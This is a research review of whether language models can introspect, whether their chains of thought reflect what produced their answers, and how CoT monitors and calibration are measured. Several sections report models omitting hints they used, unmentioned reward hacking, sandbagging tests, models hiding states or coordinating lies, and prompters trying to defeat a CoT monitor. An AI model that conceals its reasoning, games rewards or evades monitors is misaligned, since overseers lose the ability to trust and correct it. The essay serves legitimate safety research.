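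Researchers can check a model's prediction about the second letter of its response by running the model, but they have no known correct answers to compare with its reports about its goals. Training on reports that people can check would help with such reports only if its effects carried over to them. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the effects did not consistently carry over even to other tests of self-knowledge.

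In Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey gave a more basic reason for wanting models to have access to their own states, which is that it is bad if one part of a model is doing something dangerous and another part has no information about it. But a model that can report its state truthfully may also be better at hiding it. Lindsey expects that, if introspection becomes reliable, researchers who study model internals may mainly build lie detectors for self-reports. Binder and colleagues add that copies of a model could tell consistent lies without communicating, by each predicting what the others would say.

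### How often access fails, and why it might improve

Most of the injection attempts failed, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in a successful trial, researchers can verify only that the model noticed something and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also said that the all-caps pattern seemed overly intense, but it may have made that up. Lindsey told Scientific American that Claude is probably making things up when it describes its conscious experience.

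The models in *Looking Inward* could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Self-simulation would explain this, because writing a story takes hundreds of passes through the network and the model had only one pass to simulate it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks their models succeeded at have no practical use, since anyone can find out what a model would do by running it.

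They and Lindsey still think that access could improve. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, did best overall. GPT-3.5, the weakest model that Binder and colleagues tested, had almost no advantage in predicting itself. Capability was a poor guide to detection among Lindsey's other models. But if self-simulation is the mechanism, models should get better at it as they learn to do more steps without writing them down. The same change would make their chains of thought less informative.

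The tests may also understate what models can do. Lindsey told VentureBeat that his experiments were "on hard mode", because the models had not been trained on the task and had to introspect within a single pass. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In its answers, the model denied any injection, but its internal layers showed clear signs of having detected one. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

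Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, is more doubtful. After repeating the published injection experiments on a wide range of models, Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Only developers can examine the models that most plausibly have real access, so Shiller thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

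## The view that self-reports are inference, not observation

Shiller's doubts about the injection experiments fit a broader view that language models describe their own workings without observing them. On this view, a model works out the description from text it can see, repeats what people write about themselves, or makes something up. Suppose a doctor asks the model from the introduction why it chose nitrofurantoin. The model can reread its answer and look for a likely reason, as the doctor could, or give the reason it learned from pharmacology textbooks. Neither requires any information about the activations that produced the choice.

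Van Duijn and colleagues point to role play as well as the influence of human writing. They say a model always speaks as some character, and the same network can play one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. They describe experiments in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly lowered them. The models could have produced these scores just by knowing which answers go with frightening text, even though they seemed to be reporting a changed state.

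### People who cite the wrong reasons

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made a similar case about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The further to the right a pair lay, the more people chose it. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

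Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by applying a theory, often learned from their culture, about what usually causes such responses. For example, knit and weave seem like better reasons to prefer a pair of stockings than its position on a table. If this proposal is correct, people should explain their responses accurately when the real cause is a plausible one, and someone who never took part should explain those responses equally well.

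Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. They asked women to read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details independently: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers calculated each detail's actual influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. Observers who never saw the application answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive.

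The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual influence | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right only about intelligence, a trait the culture has clear rules for judging. The observers' guesses about intelligence were just as good, correlating at 0.98 with the actual influence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of introspection if observers given a general description of the situation can match it. Researchers now apply much the same test to language models.

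Critics of this work have a reasonable case. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that cues about what the experimenters wanted could explain their data. A later reanalysis of the counsellor experiment found evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. The position effect is not entirely robust either. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed results and another, with socks, that found the effect only when people were short of time.

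*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that the stocking experiment tested people's knowledge of what caused their decision, not their introspection of the deciding itself. This may defend human introspection, but it does little to help people who oversee AI systems, because they often want to know what caused a decision.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to and what they currently feel, and know more than observers do about their own emotions and plans. Their work therefore bears most directly on a model's explanations of why it gave an answer. It fits cases where models use a hint without mentioning it, or describe doing textbook arithmetic that their networks did not perform. It is less relevant to whether a model can report that a particular concept is active.

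### What an outsider could learn at the same cost

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison with observers into a definition of introspection for AI. They were responding to Comșa and Shanahan, who require only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person says "I have a fever", the report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have learned the same thing by reading the thermometer.

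Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. The process can still make mistakes. The definition limits the third party's computation because an outsider might be able to extract the same information with a probe that needs much more. If a model could get that information from its own internal configuration with little computation, that would count as introspection and would save the outsider the work.

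Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature. They asked the models for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and varied whether the prompt called for a factual sentence, a crazy one or neither. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than behind other models' sentences, and in both cases they did no better than guessing.

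This undermines the temperature example but is weaker evidence against introspection in general. Temperature changes the word probabilities after the network has computed them, and Comșa and Shanahan note that a model has no direct access to the setting. So the models may have had nothing inside the network to observe.

*In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Aoki and colleagues, tested whether models could control a state that their activations do contain. The researchers told four open-weight models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. They did not tell the models that a probe was computing the score from their activations, for instance by measuring how positive the sentence's internal representation was. Because the words never changed, an outside observer could not tell what the score measured. In the main sentiment test, the probe's readings rose over the 50 turns,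 but they also rose when the researchers rewarded the opposite or gave random scores. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and datasets. The models thus showed no reliable control over a private state, though a model might still be able to report a state that it can't control.

### An alarm that is right for the wrong reason

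Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states and not just on the input. This condition is not enough on its own, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. For example, a model uses an internal representation of sentiment to label a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. So they also require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another representation. "This review is positive" is a first-order judgement about the review, while "My answer was a guess" is a second-order judgement about how the model reached its answer.

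The main example is the simple rule from the introduction, which prints "my activations were altered" when the norm (size) of a model's activations exceeds a threshold. Suppose the activations at some point are just two numbers, 3 and 4. Their norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A researcher tampers with the model by adding 6 and 8, which gives 9 and 12, with a norm of 15. A rule with a threshold of 10 correctly reports the tampering.

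The rule has privileged access, because the norm does not appear in the prompt. Its report is also accurate and caused by the state. But nothing in the rule represents activations or tampering. If a programmer changed the printed sentence to "it is raining", the mechanism would work as before. Singh and colleagues compare such a detector to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless some larger system uses it as one.

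They contrast this with "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding a tax to a price. A reflective program can also obtain and act on a description of those values, such as the fact that one of them is a number called "price". Language models use their internal states in the ordinary way. To meet the second-order condition, a model must also represent those states as its own.

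Accurate reports can't show which kind of mechanism a model has, so Singh and colleagues suggest other evidence. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many sorts of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, perhaps to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that normally triggers it. The threshold rule fails these tests. If a researcher adds −6 and −8 to the original activations of 3 and 4, the result is −3 and −4, but the norm is still 5, so the rule doesn't detect the change. An unusual prompt that raised the norm to 15 would trigger the rule even if nobody had tampered with the activations. The many injections that open-weight models reported after an odd prompt look like this sort of false alarm. The distinction between mechanisms matters in practice because anyone who relies on a model's reports needs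 to know when they will fail.

### Whether people would meet the conditions

The demand for privileged access applies to people as well as machines. Nisbett and Wilson found that people lacked such access when explaining their judgements, though they would presumably have it when reporting whether they were hungry.

Requiring second-order computation sets a stricter standard than people apply to each other in daily life. When a friend says "I'm hungry", nobody asks whether her brain represents the hunger or merely has a circuit that triggers the words. Scientists already ask such questions about animals. As Singh and colleagues recount, sceptics offered first-order explanations for experiments in which animals seemed to know when they were uncertain, and the debate advanced only when researchers combined behavioural and neural evidence. The standard presupposes a family of theories on which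 introspection consists of representing one's own mental states, and philosophers disagree about whether human self-knowledge works that way.

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, holds that we infer our own thoughts rather than observe them directly. In his theory, a single "mindreading" faculty provides all our knowledge of thoughts such as judgements and intentions, whether our own or other people's. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) describes this self-interpretation as fast and unconscious, which would explain why it feels like direct observation.

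If Carruthers is right, a model that infers its own state from evidence is doing roughly what people do, and it would be unfair to deny it self-knowledge for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues accept that models could meet this looser standard more easily. They criticize the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own hidden states, a claim they think phrases like "introspective awareness" suggest.

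The practical objection still holds, because the value of an interpretation depends on the evidence behind it. A review of Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces his view to Gilbert Ryle, who thought that people learn about themselves in the same ways they learn about others, but from somewhat different data. A person interpreting herself can draw on sensations and mental images that nobody else has, while a model that only rereads the conversation has the same evidence as the user. The model's account would be worth more if it also used information from its activations, even if it reached its conclusion by inference.

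### What remains open

None of this shows that language models lack introspection, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Their simple classifiers matched the models on existing tests, so those tests do not require privileged access, but a better test might. They also expect that developers could train models to distinguish injected concepts from unusual prompts, but that ability alone would not satisfy the second-order condition. They offer no direct test for this condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. This weakens their position, because there is little basis for saying that a model fails a condition nobody can yet test directly.

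Song and colleagues also accept that larger or better models might introspect, and they cite Binder and colleagues' trained models as evidence of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that models can have such access on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

There is more direct evidence against the claim that self-reports are always made up. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers trained the model only on examples of choices, never on descriptions of the preferences. Early in training, its choices already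 followed the assigned preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated only weakly with its choices, at 0.25. After further training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

Nisbett and Wilson had dismissed similar results from stockbrokers and clinical psychologists because they could have been reciting the rules of their profession. That explanation does not work here, because there is no published rule for how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine.

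In 32 matched pairs of models that chose about equally well, the researchers then measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for describing. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. So the accurate descriptions seem to draw partly on the same internal source as the choices. That source could still be first-order, since a model can use a preference both to choose and to describe without representing that preference as its own.

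## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Nisbett and Wilson knew one real cause of shoppers' choices, so they could tell that the shoppers' explanations were incomplete. Researchers test chains of thought similarly, by planting a cause in the prompt, like the pharmacist's recommendation in the introduction. They also delete parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

These methods can give opposite results for the same model because some test whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, while others test whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer. In the thyroid experiment, the model could not reach the diagnosis without writing out its reasoning, yet the text left out something that influenced the result. Another model might mention every influence in text it didn't need to reach its answer.

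### The first tests

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested models on similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that reviews this work, the feature affected the models' answers but did not appear in any of the chains of thought.

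In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then let the models answer. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks, and also with model size. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than both smaller and much larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this pattern holds for other model families. Its title refers to a weakness of the measure, which scores a model as unfaithful if it can answer an easy question without writing, even if its explanation is correct.

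### Anthropic's planted hints

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the planted-cause test to models trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the researchers assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

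"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models mention the hints they use to answer questions. It used six kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a claim about what the model had answered before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a snippet of the grading code, and an answer key obtained without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Training with rewards for correct outcomes raised these rates modestly, then stopped helping.

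Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made models use the hints more often, but the models mentioned using them in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who relied on the chains of thought to detect this shortcut would have missed it in nearly every case.

The test is flawed because a model may switch answers by chance. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) for an earlier version of the test, in which the hint gave the correct answer. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. The test would count a switch like that as unfaithful if the model didn't mention the hint,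 even though the hint hadn't caused it.

Anthropic's follow-up work corrects for guessing evenly among all the options, but METR points out that this correction is too small if the model has already ruled some of them out. This flaw can't explain the whole result. Even if half of Claude's switches were due to chance, its rate would rise only from 25% to 50%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that calling written reasoning unfaithful because it did not mention the hint assumes a network's computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. This is a good reason not to call every omission a false account, but the objection matters less to an overseer who needs to know that a leaked answer key decided the result.

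### The same test on twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Excluding the visual pattern hint, which had little effect, the hints moved the models to the wrong option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

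It did so in 69.7% of cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. OLMo-3.1 and QwQ both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 81.0% and 56.3% respectively.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, mentioning a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases but a supposed earlier answer of their own in only 35.5%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible explanation is that a hint gives the model something to write about only when it conflicts with the model's own working. If so, chains of thought would be better at showing where a hint conflicted with a model's working than where the model used one as a shortcut.

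DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model itself may have changed, so the higher score doesn't mean the model became more open.

### What reaches the user

Most users read the final answer, not the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong option suggested by the hint.

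| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with the keywords appearing in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

*Lie to Me* describes this gap as models suppressing what they recognise, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, so a short reply that names the option and omits the professor follows the instruction. The search may also overcount mentions in the reasoning, since common words such as "source" and "evaluation" can easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens. Still, someone who monitors only the answers will miss much of what the chains of thought reveal.

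### Deleting one step at a time

Hint tests show what the written reasoning leaves out. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the answer depends on what the reasoning contains by removing single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. They calculated necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when the model is given only that sentence.

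Their example is a review that reads "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps and called the review negative. Removing any one step didn't change the answer, and any one step alone was enough to produce it, so 0% of the steps were necessary and 100% were sufficient. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps. When the researchers removed the step about the emphasis in "very, very", or the one about the lack of positive words, the answer changed to positive. Of its steps, 44% were necessary and 67% were sufficient.

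Basu and Chakraborty combine the figures into one score:

Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

For this review, MiniMax-M2.5 scores 0.44 × 0.33, or about 0.15, and GPT-5.4 scores 0. A score near 1 means that the model's answer depends on nearly every step and that no single step is enough to produce it.

The table shows results for five models on classifying reviews and on school-level mathematics.

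| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning of most general-purpose models "decorative" and that of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 genuine. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but their evidence for this is weak and their argument is partly circular. They count Grok-4's reasoning mode among the models without such training, but acknowledge that its developer has not said how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour.

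Low necessity is also hard to interpret, because reasoning often repeats itself. In one medical example, the model lists a patient's symptoms, then gives the diagnosis and the letter of the answer in step 11, the last step. Step 11 remains when step 3 is deleted, so the answer will probably stay the same even if step 3 helped the model write step 11. The model can also still read the question and may work out the missing step again.

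Basu and Chakraborty also made models answer without written steps, to distinguish unneeded text from text that is needed but repetitive. Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on the mathematics with written steps and 2% without them, although hardly any single step was necessary. They call this "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs to write but no particular sentence matters. However, the same model scored 3% when it had to label reviews as positive or negative directly. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and rejected that explanation, but a score so far below chance is hard to explain any other way.

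Reviews written for the study gave a more convincing result. The share of Claude Opus's reasoning steps that were necessary rose from 3% when a review contained a single cue to 35% when cues conflicted, such as praise for the story and scorn for the acting. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B showed smaller rises. This fits the argument that models rely more on their written reasoning when the task gives them something to work out.

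### Looking inside the network

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, altered activations instead of sentences. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that each roughly match one concept. In five models with at most 9 billion parameters, they recorded which features were active when the model answered directly and when it answered after writing its reasoning. Then they removed the features active in both cases and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

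The two sets of features overlapped considerably, and removing the shared ones usually had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other features. But the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect, as cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect. In a case study, some shared concepts that drove the answer did not appear in the text. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so their results do not cover cases where the written reasoning changed the answer.

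In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) looked for undisclosed influences between reasoning steps. They worked out which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measured how much the model's prediction of that step also depended on the rest of the earlier text. If step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4, but step 1 also makes it much more probable, step 1 counts as an undisclosed influence, though it could be a harmless one, such as a choice of notation. The share of undisclosed influence was higher when the model was less certain, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written steps accurately record how the model reached it.

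### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

METR's main objection to the hint tests, similar to that of Emmons and colleagues, is that a model can use a hint as plain as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 hints that ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One was a software update note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

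To rule out lucky guesses, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint. If Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3 235B then got one right when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

METR scored the reasoning by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge using the hint. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the hint out. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it falsely credits a dream instead of the hint, but it meets the relaxed standard because it shows all the arithmetic.

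The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard hints, but by the relaxed standard they almost never failed when they needed to reason in writing to decode the hint. METR found only three of 21,272 such runs that plausibly hid both the steps and the use of the hint, and it suspected those might be labelling errors.

METR then used OpenAI's o3 model as a detector, showing it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt or the hint. The detector correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught about 99% of the runs that used a hint when the hint was so easy that the model being tested did not need to reason about it. The detector could therefore tell that a hint had been used even from chains of thought that failed the strict standard.

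Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to defeat the detector or make the reasoning unfaithful. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers in trees and stars, and the model played along but still wrote out the arithmetic. No prompt produced reasoning that the detector missed, because the disguises made the text look strange.

There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. METR told the models to use the hints, which may have made them easier to spot. The detector was also comparing different kinds of text, because the runs with hints came from problems the model could not solve and the runs without hints came from problems it could. METR does not claim that its result covers every behaviour, and it expects that simple influences, such as the effect of an applicant's race or sex on how a model rates a CV, may leave no trace in the reasoning, much like the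 patient's sex in the thyroid experiment.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures monitorability rather than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, using long multiplication as an example. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its text is then an incomplete record of its computation, but a monitor that can supply the fact can still follow the reasoning easily.

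OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of the three kinds named in the introduction:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
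- *Outcome-property* evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check separately, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it from the reasoning.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it clears). Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks. The monitor flags 80 of those and clears 810 of the 900 honest ones, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0.

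*CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why it uses this score rather than F1, a common alternative that also depends on how often the model misbehaves. If the agent cheated on only 10 tasks, the same monitor would still score 0.72. This makes the score useful for comparing the transparency of models that misbehave at different rates, but it doesn't show what share of the monitor's flags are correct, which an overseer needs to know. Nearly half would be correct with 100 cheats, but only about one in thirteen with 10 cheats, because the monitor would flag 8 cheats and 99 honest tasks.

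Random variation also distorts the intervention tests. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and a change with no real effect will often seem to have a small one. The monitor then loses points for missing an influence that was not there. Guan and colleagues now use about 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to calculate the score. On a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), one model had appeared to become less monitorable late in training. Under the new rule, the model showed too little sandbagging at that stage for a reliable score, so the apparent fall disappeared.

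Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI found that a smaller model with more time to reason could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Results were clearly worse on a test of whether the models' reasoning showed that they were trying to please the user.

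OpenAI and Anthropic made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings on length seem to conflict. OpenAI gave the same model more or less time to reason and found a benefit from longer reasoning. Anthropic compared chains in which the model happened to write more or less, and found that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did. A model may write more on a question because it is constructing a justification. Across the twelve models he tested, Young found no consistent link between length and faithfulness.

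Monitors also did better when they could ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The improvement was smaller when they saw the model's reply without its new chain of thought. As in Young's comparison, the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies to the user.

### Why the rates disagree

In Anthropic's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint 39% of the time. Young's experiment produced estimates of 74.8% and 94.8% from a single set of runs. Those two estimates differ only in the classifier, the program that decides whether a piece of reasoning counts as faithful.

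Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to all 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, as the only judge, gave 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet.

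The gap was largest for hints that apply social pressure.

| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, barely above the roughly 54% expected by chance given how often each method called the reasoning faithful. In 883 cases the search and panel called the reasoning faithful and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice.

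The methods give different results because they test for different things. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggests B. Working through it myself, I also get B." The phrase search finds the mention of the professor and counts the reasoning as faithful. Sonnet checks whether the stated reasoning depends on the hint, and would count this example as unfaithful because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. If the model would have chosen C without the hint, Sonnet's verdict describes the reasoning better. But the mention alone would be enough to alert an overseer that the professor's opinion might have influenced the answer.

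Human judgements can help choose between classifiers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic scores, including one based on removing steps, with human labels, and concludes that such scores fail where the model's answer is wrong. Those are often the cases an overseer most wants to check. The labels need careful interpretation, because the benchmark's documentation and data were inconsistent about what its four label codes meant. Human readers also see only the text, so they can't confirm what happened in the network.

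### What would settle the question

Researchers can prove that a chain of thought omits a particular cause, but not that it includes every cause. A model that passes a test with a planted hint may still omit other influences that the researchers didn't think to test. Experiments therefore can't settle whether written reasoning is faithful in general, but they can establish which kinds of influence reliably appear in the text, and on which kinds of task.

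Even that requires knowing what caused the answer, and METR describes a trade-off. Researchers know the cause when they have planted it themselves, but reading the reasoning is least useful when the cause is easy to know. One solution is to train a model to have a specific hidden tendency, such as favouring one supplier when it writes purchasing plans. Researchers could then remove the activations behind the tendency to confirm that it affects the plans, and give the model long tasks that it fails without written reasoning.

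The model would also need an incentive to keep the tendency out of its text. Readers who did not know about the tendency would then try to identify it, and the study would report results for several classifiers and definitions. If the readers could identify the tendency whenever the model needed many steps of reasoning to act on it, that would strongly support using chains of thought to detect plans. If the model could act on it through a long chain of thought that it needed, and the readers still found nothing, METR's reassuring result would not extend to models that have something to hide.

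## Does a model's confidence track whether it is right?

A chain of thought is hard to check because nobody can see everything that produced the answer. Researchers can check confidence more easily, by comparing it with whether the model's answers are right. The result still depends on the measure they use, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures applied to ten answers

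Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

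The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

For each answer, c is the confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake gets the highest score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

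Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and states 90% confidence every time. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model states 60% every time, the score improves to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. It is now perfectly calibrated, but its constant confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

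| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for five (all right), 30% for five (one right) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The model in the last row is less well calibrated than the one whose stated confidence is always 60%, but it is far more useful, because a doctor who checked only the five answers marked 30% would catch every mistake.

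### Where a confidence estimate comes from

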